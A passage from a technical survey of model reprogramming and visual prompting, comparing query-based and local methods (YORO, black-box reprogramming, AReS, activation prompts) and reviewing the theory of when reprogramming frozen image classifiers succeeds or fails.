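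*You Only Reprogram Once* compares these methods on 11 datasets and four versions of CLIP, with 16 training pictures per class. A single program with plain class names averages 63.4 per cent accuracy, and richer descriptions raise this to 70.0. Using separate programs for groups of descriptions raises it only to 71.4, so most of the improvement comes from the descriptions. The paper's own method, YORO, reaches 77.2 per cent without any program by treating a picture's similarities to the same descriptions as a list of scores. Training a program afterwards lowers the average slightly, to 77.0. YORO is not the most accurate in every case. For example, on satellite pictures with one version of CLIP, separate programs reach 88.5 per cent and YORO 82.3.

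YORO is unusual in using text descriptions more like measurements than labels. Its rule can give a description of a thistle positive or negative weight in the score for an artichoke, whereas in the method of Cai and colleagues a description can only count towards its own class.

### Learning a program from queries

YORO doesn't need gradients, but training a program normally does, and a hosted service doesn't return them. Tsai and colleagues solved this with black-box adversarial reprogramming, which estimates the gradient from the scores alone. Let $W$ hold the program's trainable values and let $f(W)$ be the loss on a batch of pictures. The method draws a random direction $u_j$ of length one, moves the program a small distance $\beta$ in that direction and measures the slope $s_j$ of the loss. The slopes from several directions together give the estimated gradient $\bar g$:

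$$s_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(f(W+\beta u_j) - f(W)\Big), \qquad \bar g = \frac{b}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} s_j\, u_j$$

If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.298, the slope is −0.2. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it steps along $u_j$. It would have stepped the other way if the loss had risen. A single random direction captures only a small part of the true gradient, so the method averages over $q$ directions and scales the result by $b$, the number of values in $W$.

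Each picture goes to the service once with the current program and once with each of the $q$ altered programs. The total number of training queries is therefore

$$\text{steps} \times \text{batch size} \times (q+1)$$

Tsai and colleagues used batches of 20, so 1,000 steps with ten directions would take 220,000 queries. Using fewer directions reduces the number of queries but makes the gradient estimate noisier. In their autism task, a 200 by 200 picture sits inside a 299 by 299 image, which leaves 148,203 colour values for the program, and each direction measures only one slope. The method also needs scores, because a change of 0.01 would hardly ever alter the top label. If a service returned only labels, the estimated gradient would usually be zero.

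They chose medical tasks because labelled medical images are scarce and expensive. The tasks were recognising autism from maps of correlations between brain regions (two classes), detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy (five classes), and detecting melanoma (seven classes). They report that programs learned from queries performed about as well as programs learned with gradients, and clearly better than fine-tuning. They also reprogrammed two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision, for the autism task, for less than 24 dollars in total.

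Later tests were much less favourable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, applied the method to an ImageNet vision transformer and ten datasets, using all the training pictures. It averaged 20.4 per cent, against 56.8 per cent for a program learned with gradients. One likely reason is that most of these datasets have many more classes. Eight of the ten have between 37 and 397, while the medical tasks have at most seven. BlackVIP, a 2023 method that uses a small extra network to produce a different pattern for each picture, reached only 34.8 per cent.

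### Consulting the service only once

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called AReS that uses the service only at the start. They send it each training picture once and record the scores. On their own computer, they freeze a publicly available image encoder, add one linear layer and train that layer to reproduce the service's scores. They call this step priming, and its loss for each picture is

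$$-\sum_j p_{S,j} \log p_{L,j}$$

where $p_{S,j}$ and $p_{L,j}$ are the probabilities that the service and the local model give to label $j$. If the service is an ImageNet classifier, the local model still answers with ImageNet labels at this stage, even for pictures of flowers. They then learn a program for the local model with ordinary gradients, using probabilistic mapping where the labels differ, and never query the service again.

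This saves almost all the queries, but the user has to run the local model on every new picture, whereas with an ordinary program the service does that computing. Because the service's model never performs the new task, AReS would be of little use to an attacker who mainly wants free computation.

The local model also accounts for much of AReS's accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten classes, AReS reached 85.7 per cent with 16 labelled pictures per class and CLIP as the service, against 77.3 for black-box adversarial reprogramming and 73.3 for BlackVIP. But a program and a linear probe on the local model reached 80.1 per cent without any service, so using CLIP added 5.6 points. With only four pictures per class, AReS did worse than BlackVIP, at 66.1 against 69.3 per cent.

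The benefit also depends on what the service returns. When it returned the five highest scores, AReS reached 85.0 per cent on the same task, almost as much as with all ten. When it returned only the top label, AReS fell to 70.7 per cent, about the same as a local program with no help from the service (70.6).

Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial services on EuroSAT, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They asked it to give a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class. Without an added pattern, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Patterns learned from queries hardly changed its accuracy. Black-box adversarial reprogramming reached 59.1 per cent for 72 dollars and BlackVIP 60.1 per cent for 101 dollars, including the cost of classifying the test pictures. In one example, GPT-4o's written answer mentioned the added pattern and still described the flower correctly. A pattern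 that a model can identify and ignore is a poor way to control it, although a few tests on one model can't show whether this is true of newer ones.

AReS reached 87.2 per cent with GPT-4o for 30 cents. With Clarifai it reached 83.2 per cent for 20 cents, while the two query-based methods reached 68.1 per cent for 48 dollars and 72.1 per cent for 67 dollars. Local training with no service reached 80.1 per cent, so AReS improved on it by 7.1 points with GPT-4o and 3.1 points with Clarifai. With LLaVA, an open model that accepts images and text, AReS reached only 73.1 per cent, so local training alone would have been better.

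With a weak local model, accuracy can also fall below what the service achieves on its own. On food pictures, CLIP scored 85.9 per cent with text descriptions alone, and AReS scored 68.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that goes back to the service when priming shows that the local model is too weak. This raised the average over ten datasets from 65.4 to 69.3 per cent but required more queries.

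They support the method with a bound on the expected loss $R$ of the two models, each with its best program:

$$R_{\text{local}} - \epsilon \;\leq\; R_{\text{service}} \;\leq\; R_{\text{local}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the average difference between the two models' outputs. The left-hand inequality follows almost immediately from assuming that this difference is small even after reprogramming, so it is not evidence that priming makes the difference small. The right-hand inequality relies on the assumption that the service's model remains at least as good as the local one. Their own experiments cast doubt on this assumption. With a ResNet-101 as the service, the primed local model averaged 49.9 per cent, while reprogramming the service's model with gradients gave 45.9 per cent.

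The table covers three tests, and accuracies are comparable only within the same test. The ResNet-18 figures come from *You Only Reprogram Once* and use enlarged pictures for every method. The other figures come from Zhang and colleagues. Hours are totals for all ten datasets, and query counts cover both training and testing.

| Test | Method | Access to the original model | Training | Average accuracy (%) |
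|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 12 datasets, all training pictures | Program, iterative mapping | Weights | 200 passes | 43.2 |
| ResNet-18, 12 datasets, all training pictures | Program, BLM+ mapping | Weights | 200 passes | 50.7 |
| ResNet-18, 12 datasets, all training pictures | Program, learned label weights | Weights | 200 passes | 60.8 |
| ResNet-18, 12 datasets, all training pictures | YORO, no trained program | Queries with full scores | 1 pass | 69.1 |
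| ResNet-18, 12 datasets, all training pictures | YORO, then a trained program | Weights | 21 passes | 71.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten datasets, 16 pictures per class | Text descriptions only | 0.12 million queries | None | 57.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten datasets, 16 pictures per class | Black-box adversarial reprogramming | 613 million queries | 185.6 hours | 61.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten datasets, 16 pictures per class | BlackVIP | 754 million queries | 197.5 hours | 62.9 |
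| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten datasets, 16 pictures per class | AReS | 0.02 million queries | 3.7 hours | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten datasets, 16 pictures per class | Program learned with gradients | Weights | 9.8 hours | 74.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, ten datasets, all training pictures | Black-box adversarial reprogramming | 1,724 million queries | 668.2 hours | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, ten datasets, all training pictures | BlackVIP | 2,586 million queries | 757.6 hours | 34.8 |
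| ViT-B/16 classifier, ten datasets, all training pictures | Program on a local model only | None | Not reported | 45.3 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, ten datasets, all training pictures | AReS | 0.2 million queries | 22.4 hours | 50.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, ten datasets, all training pictures | Program learned with gradients | Weights | 39.6 hours | 56.8 |

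## Why does input reprogramming work, and when does it fail?

Full access to a model and long training do not guarantee a working program. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram a small convolutional network from recognising handwritten Chinese digits to recognising Arabic ones, which they expected to be easy. The reprogrammed network got 19.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A program for AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, reached 90.1 per cent on the same Arabic digits.

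Results like these have three main explanations. The program may reuse features that the network learned for its original task. A single pattern may work because all the new pictures need similar changes to their pixels. Or a large nonlinear network may be flexible enough that a suitable pattern exists whatever it has learned.

### Reuse of learned features

Zheng and colleagues compared 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. They trained each program on 5,000 pictures and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows nine of the 14. "Blank canvas" is the accuracy before a program is added, when the new picture is surrounded by zeros. The last two columns give a measure of gradient alignment, explained below.

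| Network | Trained on | New task | Blank canvas (%) | With program (%) | Alignment before (%) | Alignment after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | Chinese digits | 5.3 | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | Arabic digits | 14.3 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Arabic digits | 11.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 9.3 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
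| AlexNet | Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 12.8 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 9.9 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Small network | Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 9.9 | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| AlexNet | Nothing (random weights) | Arabic digits | 11.8 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| EfficientNet | Nothing (random weights) | Arabic digits | 11.8 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Networks trained on photographs handled digits far better here than networks trained on other digits did. If programs worked by reusing features, the reverse should be true, because similar tasks would be the easiest to swap. Accuracy on the blank canvas was close to guessing in almost every case, so it did not indicate which programs would succeed. The 2018 experiments with scrambled digits had already cast doubt on visual similarity as the explanation.

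The network's training data still made a large difference. AlexNet reached 90.1 per cent on Arabic digits after training on ImageNet, but only 21.8 per cent after training on Chinese digits, slightly more than the 20.5 per cent it reached with random weights.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function. Its layers develop very similar representations, and some layers no longer affect the answer, which leaves little for a program to reuse. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, while the Chinese set has 7,000 in ten. The experiments did not vary the number of pictures separately from their variety, so they can't show which matters. The results fit a modest version of the first explanation, in which broad training helps because it teaches the network many distinctions that a program can use, whether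 or not these resemble the new task.

### Do the pictures call for the same change?

Zheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $\delta$ be the program, with every value between −1 and 1, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for picture $i$ with respect to the program's pixels. For $n$ pictures, a linear approximation of the average loss is

$$L(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

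where $\ell_i$ is the loss for picture $i$ without a program. The best program under this approximation has the value −1 wherever the average gradient $g$ is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. It lowers the loss by $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $g$. This sum tends to be larger when the program covers more pixels and when the gradients of different pictures do not cancel out. The measure of alignment compares it with what the pictures would allow one by one:

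$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}$$

If a two-pixel program has gradients (3, −1) on one picture and (1, −1) on another, the average gradient is (2, −1), whose absolute values sum to 3. The absolute values of the separate gradients sum to 4 and 2, which also average 3, so $r$ is 1. If the second gradient is (−1, 1) instead, the average gradient is (1, 0) and $r$ falls to one third, because changing either pixel to help one picture now hurts the other.

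The value of $r$ falls below 1 when the gradients for two pictures have opposite signs at the same pixel. Zheng and colleagues write that orthogonal gradients are enough for $r$ to reach 1. That is true of their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), but not in general, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal and give 0.5.

Across the 14 tasks, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with alignment after learning the program (a coefficient of 0.98), but not significantly with alignment beforehand. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant correlation mostly to two outliers, the networks trained on Chinese digits. These had by far the highest initial alignment (about 92 per cent) but still failed, so initial alignment would not have predicted their failure.

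The starting values are probably high because the network overuses certain classes. Zheng and colleagues found that networks often assign nearly all blank-canvas pictures to one class or a few. Each gradient then pushes partly away from the same overused answer, so the gradients point in similar directions. Following them corrects the bias without helping the network tell a 3 from an 8. The same kind of correction is possible in a linear model, so the first-order argument leaves out the nonlinear behaviour that a program depends on.

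Englert and Lazić make a similar objection to the measure. They find the correlation after reprogramming unsurprising and see no clear way to use it for prediction. Successful reprogramming may even cause the alignment. A picture that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so once a program works, a few difficult pictures dominate the average and fewer gradients cancel out.

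The argument fits the results on program size better. Zheng and colleagues tried three frame sizes with the two ImageNet networks. AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits was 76.5 per cent with a 64-pixel-wide square, 84.6 with 128 pixels and 90.1 with the full 224. EfficientNet's accuracy on the same task rose from 70.6 to 90.6 per cent. They consider size much less important than alignment, since even small frames often worked fairly well.

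### A program for a network that has learned nothing

The third explanation is that the architecture alone provides enough material. Englert and Lazić proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and an input of $d$ numbers:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(w_j^\top x,\, 0)$$

All the weights are random. Each $w_j$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$, and each $a_j$ is $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ with equal probability. The network's answer is the sign of its output.

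The new task has two classes, which sit at opposite corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, $\rho\phi$ and $-\rho\phi$, where $\phi$ is a unit vector and $\rho$ is the distance from the centre. Each example starts at the corner of its class, and the sign of each coordinate is flipped with probability $\tfrac12 - \tau$. A small $\tau$ makes the task hard because almost half the coordinates have the wrong sign. Englert and Lazić chose this model because many pixels in MNIST are almost fully black or white.

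They prove that if the network is no wider than its input ($k \leq d$), there are programs whose expected accuracy is arbitrarily close to 100 per cent when $d$ is large enough. If $k$ grows like $d^{\alpha}$, the theorem also requires the distance $\rho$ to grow more slowly than $d^{\,1-\alpha/2}$ and the difficulty $1/\tau$ to grow more slowly than $d^{\,\alpha/2}$. With $k = \sqrt{d}$, for example, these limits are $d^{3/4}$ and $d^{1/4}$.

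The proof gives a recipe for the program. A neuron is helpful if $a_j w_j^\top\phi$ is positive, because it then either raises the output for the positive class or lowers it for the negative class. The other neurons work against the new task. The program $p$ leaves the helpful neurons alone and silences the rest:

$$w_j^\top p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is helpful} \\ -\sqrt{d/m} & \text{if it is unhelpful} \end{cases}$$

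where $m$ is the number of unhelpful neurons. These are $k$ equations with $d$ unknowns. Random weight vectors are almost certainly independent of one another, so a solution exists as long as $k$ is at most $d$.

Take as an example a network with three inputs and three neurons. The neurons have input weights (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and output weights $+1/\sqrt3$, $-1/\sqrt3$ and $-1/\sqrt3$. The class direction is $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$, with $\rho = 1$. The values of $a_j w_j^\top\phi$ are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, so only the third neuron is unhelpful. With $d = 3$ and $m = 1$, the program must subtract $\sqrt3$ from that neuron's input, and $p = (0, 0, -\sqrt3)$ does so without affecting the others. The table shows what each neuron passes on for the two corners.

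| Example | Program | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class | None | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Negative class | None | 0 | 0.577 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Positive class | $(0, 0, -\sqrt3)$ | 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Negative class | $(0, 0, -\sqrt3)$ | 0 | 0.577 | 0 | −1/3 |

Without the program, the first and third neurons cancel for the positive class, so the output is 0. The program silences the third neuron, which gives the output the correct sign for both classes. A network this small is fragile, because flipping the first coordinate of the positive example returns the output to 0. A wide network has many helpful neurons, so a few bad coordinates have little effect.

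The recipe requires full knowledge of the weights and the class direction. It shows that a program exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The theorem does not cover deep image networks.

### How training can remove the raw material

Englert and Lazić also prove a result in the opposite direction. They train the same kind of two-layer network on an orthogonally separable dataset, in which any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product and any two of different classes have a zero or negative one. Training runs for an unlimited time with infinitely small steps. In the limit, every neuron points in one of just two directions, $v_+$ or $v_-$, or vanishes. Up to a scale factor, the network becomes

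$$N(x) = \max(v_+^\top x,\, 0) - \max(v_-^\top x,\, 0)$$

The network now behaves like one with two neurons, however many it started with. A program can shift each neuron's input or silence the neuron, but it has no other neurons to use.

Suppose the label mapping is fixed and the direction $\phi$ of the new task makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the direction that this mapping needs. With $\alpha$ as that angle, the accuracy of every possible program is at most

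$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, e^{-2 d \tau^2 \cos^2\alpha}$$

With 1,000 inputs, $\tau = 0.1$ and a cosine of −0.5, the limit is 50.3 per cent, even though the task is easy. On average, 60 per cent of the coordinates are right, so a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

Englert and Lazić note that choosing a different label mapping in advance does not solve the problem, because each mapping has its own set of impossible tasks. Someone who chooses the mapping after looking at the new task can avoid this obstacle by swapping the two labels. This is another reason to fit the mapping to data, although the theorem does not guarantee that a program will then work.

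They left it to later experiments to check whether long training has this effect in practice. The networks that Zheng and colleagues trained on Chinese digits failed in a way that fits the theorem, but training for ten passes over ordinary images does not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Untrained image networks with working normalisation

Untrained networks probably did poorly in 2018 largely because of their batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a recorded mean from each activation and rescale it by a recorded variance. In a new network these values default to 0 and 1, so the layers do nothing until training updates them. Englert and Lazić instead recorded realistic values by passing a single batch of 50 pictures of random noise through each network, and changed nothing else. They then froze the network and learned a program from the 60,000 MNIST training digits.

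When the digit made up about 4.6 per cent of the blended image, the average test accuracy over five random networks of each kind was 91.8 per cent for EfficientNet-B0, 91.1 for ResNet-50, 90.9 for ResNet-101V2, 90.2 for Inception-v3, 88.8 for ResNet-50V2 and 72.0 for ResNet-152V2. Zheng and colleagues got only 11.8 per cent from an untrained EfficientNet. The two studies also combined digit and program differently and used different numbers of training pictures, so normalisation may not account for the whole gap.

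These scores do not show that an untrained network contributes much to the task. Logistic regression on the raw pixels gets about 92 per cent of MNIST right, so a random network that scores 91 per cent may only have preserved information that was already easy to extract. Results on pictures of clothing and Japanese characters were broadly similar, though several were lower. Englert and Lazić did not test CIFAR-10 or anything harder, where learned features should matter more.

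In a small experiment from their 2026 analysis of learnability, Ye and colleagues gave the program much less freedom. They froze two classifiers of upright digits that returned only labels, and used them to tell whether digits turned by 90 degrees were odd or even. The program could only apply one of four rotations to the image, then map the ten digit labels to "odd" and "even" in any combination. With 50 labelled pictures, the two trained networks had error rates of 1.0 and 0.6 per cent. With random weights, the error rates were 43.6 and 50.8 per cent even with 3,200 pictures, which is close to guessing.

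How much a network must already have learned seems to depend on how hard the task is and how freely the program can change the input. Englert and Lazić could adjust about 150,000 pixel values for most of their networks, while Ye and colleagues could choose from four rotations.

### Error bounds and their assumptions

Later theory tries to limit the error of a reprogrammed model. The overview *Model Reprogramming* (2022) presents a bound that Yang, Tsai and Chen proved in 2021, which assumes a one-to-one label mapping among other conditions:

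$$\text{error on new task} \;\leq\; \text{error on original task} + \text{representation distance}$$

The distance in the bound is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the network's representations of its original pictures and its representations of the new pictures after the program has altered them. If each set of representations is a cloud of points, this is the average distance the points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. The bound implies that reprogramming works if the original model is good and the program makes the network represent the new pictures much like the original ones.

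This is a sufficient condition, so a large distance does not mean that the program will fail. The distance also depends on the finished program, which limits its use for planning. The bound does not explain why untrained networks can be reprogrammed to classify digits. These networks have no original task on which they do well, so the first term is already large and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

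Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, use the neural tangent kernel, a tool from the theory of very wide networks. The kernel counts two pictures as similar if small changes to the trainable parameters affect the outputs for both in similar ways. For a sufficiently wide network, training then amounts to a form of regression with this kernel. If the kernel values for all pairs of $N$ training pictures form a matrix with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, the training error is at most

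$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \lambda_{\min}}\,\lVert Y \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a small regularisation constant and $Y$ holds the correct answers. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $\lambda_{\min}$ from 1 to 9 reduces the limit to a fifth. Chung and colleagues then connect this eigenvalue to the corresponding one for the original model and its own training data, and conclude that better original models are easier to reprogram.

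The connection assumes that the original model behaves like a kernel model, the output mapping is linear, and the input transformation is effective enough by one of two technical criteria. Chung and colleagues call the first criterion "not practically identifiable". The second is measurable, but it depends on the altered images, so a user needs an input transformation before checking it.

Great width is also hard to reconcile with a method that appeals because it trains so few parameters. In the experiments with an added border, Chung and colleagues trained only 1,344 pixel values and a small linear mapping. When the training images outnumber the trained parameters, a kernel built from those parameters has a smallest eigenvalue of exactly zero. The bound then allows an error as large as that of a model that always outputs zero.

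The experiments give the theory limited support. When Chung and colleagues deepened VGG and ResNet networks, the loss fell on both the original and the new task, as they had predicted. A plain convolutional network did not follow this pattern, and the second criterion did not hold for it either. With the learned border, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 7 to 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A fully connected input layer, which can transform the picture much more freely, reached roughly 38 to 48 per cent. A relation between losses in models that barely work is weak evidence about what makes a program succeed.

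Ye and colleagues make the fewest assumptions about the original network, which may be any fixed classifier that returns labels. They write the shortfall that remains even with unlimited data as a sum of two brackets, one for information lost in the labels and one for restrictions on the mapping:

$$\inf_{g}\Big\{\big[R_{\text{all}}(g) - R^*\big] + \big[R_{\mathcal H}(g) - R_{\text{all}}(g)\big]\Big\}$$

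Here $R^*$ is the lowest error any classifier could reach, $R_{\text{all}}(g)$ is the lowest error with program $g$ and any label table, and $R_{\mathcal H}(g)$ is the lowest error with program $g$ and a label table the method permits.

The rotated digits illustrate each kind of loss. Without rotation, even the best odd-even table left an error of 39.8 per cent for one of the networks after 3,200 pictures, because the labels for sideways digits carried too little information. When rotation was allowed but the tables could only split the digits at a single threshold, the error was 36.1 per cent, because odd and even numbers alternate. Increasing the number of pictures from 50 to 3,200 lowered these errors by only about four points. Allowing both rotation and free tables fixed the two problems, which more data would not have done.

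Ye and colleagues also bound the number of labelled pictures that programs that add a pattern need to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best error the method allows. For the network types they cover, this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of trainable pixel values plus the complexity of the mapping, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. A frame around a 28 by 28 digit on a 224 by 224 canvas has 148,176 trainable values, which suggests about 15 million pictures for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with constants ignored. Zheng and colleagues reached 90 per cent with 5,000. The bound covers the worst case and greatly overstates the number of pictures ordinary digits require.

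None of these analyses provides a test that can reliably predict whether a given network will fail on a new task before anyone has learned a program. Ye and colleagues give an upper limit on the shortfall, which can be estimated from data when the model returns scores. A small value shows that a given program and mapping can do well, but a large value is inconclusive. A trial run may be more informative. In their rotated-digit experiment, 50 pictures were enough to distinguish the working combination, with about 1 per cent error, from the other three, with 36 to 47 per cent. However, that search covered only four rotations and 1,024 label tables, and a poor result from 50 pictures would not rule out success with a program of 148,176 values.

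## What changes when the pattern is added to a hidden layer instead?

An input program reaches the deeper layers of a network only through the earlier ones. Someone who controls the running model can add the learned pattern further in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, call such a pattern an activation prompt. (They are a different team from the one behind AReS.)

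### One learned offset

Let $z^{(l)}$ be the activations that layer $l$ returns, with $z^{(0)} = x$ for the image itself. An activation prompt $\delta^{(l)}$ is an array of the same size, and the network continues from the sum

$$\tilde z^{(l)} = z^{(l)} + \delta^{(l)}$$

The offset is the same for every image, but it can have a different value for each channel at each position. With $l = 0$ the pattern goes onto the pixels, so adding a program to the image is a special case. To learn the offset, an optimiser solves

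$$\min_{\delta^{(l)}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta^{(l)}),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the frozen network, $y_i$ is the right answer for image $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the same log-probability loss as for an input program. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024) instead steers the model with activations recorded from its own runs.

The choice of layer determines how much work each training step takes. Let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input. The gradient for the offset is then

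$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta^{(l)}} = J_{l+1}^\top J_{l+2}^\top \cdots J_L^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^{(L)}}$$

Training a program on the pixels requires backpropagating through all $L$ layers, whereas training an offset added near the end of the network requires backpropagating through only the last few, without keeping the activations of earlier layers in memory.

In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues placed the offset before the last three blocks of layers. Training took 6.3 gigabytes of memory and 41 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 12.2 gigabytes and 72 seconds for input prompting. In ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, they placed the offset at the third of 24 blocks. Most of the network still lay above it, so training was only slightly faster, at 262 seconds per pass instead of 280. The paper gives the number of passes as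 100 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the total training time is unclear.

### How much the offset adds to a new output layer

The main comparison uses the full training sets of 19 image datasets, including bird species, car models, textures, house numbers and satellite pictures. Both networks were originally trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-101, average (%) | Gain over linear probe | ViT-L/16, average (%) | Gain over linear probe |
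|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.8 | – | 85.2 | – |
| Input prompting | 76.0 | 0.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 |
| Normalisation tuning | 79.8 | 4.1 | 88.5 | 3.3 |
| Activation prompt | 80.5 | 4.7 | 89.2 | 4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7 | 15.9 | 92.3 | 7.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that they used no label mapping and trained a new output layer for every prompting method, as in a linear probe. Most of the reported accuracy comes from this layer. The offset adds 4.7 points over a linear probe on ResNet-101 and 4.0 on ViT-L/16, or about 29 and 56 per cent of the gap between a linear probe and full fine-tuning.

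The trained output layer also explains why input prompting does so much better here than in the work of Bahng and colleagues, who kept the classifiers' original output layers. With that layer in place, the pattern on the pixels adds almost nothing to ResNet-101's accuracy, and on eight of the 19 datasets it lowers accuracy below the probe's. A blank pattern would have matched the probe, so the drop is more likely due to poor optimisation or overfitting than to a limit on what a pattern can express.

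The gains vary widely between datasets. On photographed house numbers, the activation prompt raises accuracy from 66.3 to 87.3 per cent on ResNet-101 and from 65.8 to 88.9 per cent on ViT-L/16. On traffic signs, it adds almost 11 points for both models. Without these two datasets, the average gain falls to 3.4 points for ResNet-101 and 2.4 for ViT-L/16. A trained program also helped YORO most on these two kinds of picture. To keep the details that distinguish their classes, a frozen network seems to need some change before its last layer.

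With ResNet-101, activation prompts beat input prompts on all 19 datasets tested by Zhang and colleagues. With ViT-L/16, their table shows input prompts slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, although they write that activation prompts won on all 19. Activation prompts also won on all seven datasets tested with CLIP as the frozen model, by 3.6 points on average. With only 1,000 training pictures per task, they led by 4.3 points on ResNet-101 and by just over one point on ViT-L/16.

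### Why the best layer differs between architectures

Zhang and colleagues tried the offset at many depths. It worked best in the deeper layers of convolutional networks and in the shallow layers of vision transformers. Shallow layers also worked best for CLIP and for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

Adding the offset directly to the new output layer's input features would be redundant. It would only add a constant to each class's score, as a program does in a linear model, and the output layer can already learn such constants. In a convolutional network, a deep offset therefore has to be added at an earlier layer.

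Zhang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an offset works best where the activations describe the whole image instead of small patches. In a convolutional network, only the deeper layers respond to whole objects and scenes, whereas a transformer can relate distant patches in its first layer. To measure this, they computed the attention distance, which is the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on. In ViT-L/16, this distance generally falls from the first layer to the twelfth and rises slightly after the fifteenth, which roughly matches how the accuracy of activation prompts changes with depth.

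A second measurement fits this explanation less well. The researchers compared how the layers of the two networks represent the same images, and found that the deep layers of ResNet-101 resemble the middle layers of ViT-L/16. If this resemblance determined the best place to add the pattern, that place should be near the middle of the transformer, but they chose the third block. All of this evidence is correlational. An offset added early in a transformer also passes through many more rounds of attention than one added late, which could produce the preference for early blocks regardless of attention distance.

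### A theorem for a two-layer transformer

Zhang and colleagues also analyse the preference mathematically in a much simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Each image consists of $P$ patches, and each patch is one of four patterns plus a little random noise. Exactly one patch shows $v_1$ or $v_2$, and which of the two it shows determines the image's class. All the other patches show a background pattern, $v_3$ or $v_4$.

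In this model the attention distance is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big|\,i - \arg\max_{j}\,\langle k_j, q_i\rangle\Big|$$

where $q_i$ is the query vector of patch $i$, $k_j$ is the key vector of patch $j$, and a large product means strong attention. If the first of four patches attends most to the fourth and the other three attend most to themselves, the distance is 3/4. Zhang and colleagues show that it falls from $(1+d_A)/P$ in the first layer to $1/P$ in the second, where $d_A \geq 1$ is the distance between the deciding patch and the one that matches it.

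The theorem says that training reaches zero error on new images with

$$N_1 = \Theta(P) \qquad \text{or} \qquad N_2 = \Theta(P^2 \log P)$$

samples, for an offset in the first or the second layer respectively. The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the order of", with constants ignored. For the 196 patches of a standard vision transformer, the two expressions come to 196 and roughly 203,000.

The difference arises because attention in the first layer mixes the deciding patch with the background. Afterwards, the share of $v_1$ in that patch is

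$$\lambda_1 = \frac{e^{\beta^2}}{e^{\beta^2} + P - 1}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the attention focuses. With $\beta = 1$ and 196 patches, only 1.4 per cent of the signal is left. An offset in the second layer has to grow much larger to direct attention back to such a faint signal, and the sample requirement grows with the size of the offset.

The proof needs strong assumptions about the network and the data. It assumes that every neuron in the pretrained network already represents exactly one of the four patterns, including the two that decide the new task, so the theorem describes a network that has already learned what the new task requires. The attention matrices only rescale and reorder the patches. In the data, the patterns are at right angles to one another, except for the two background patterns, and the noise must shrink as the number of patches grows.

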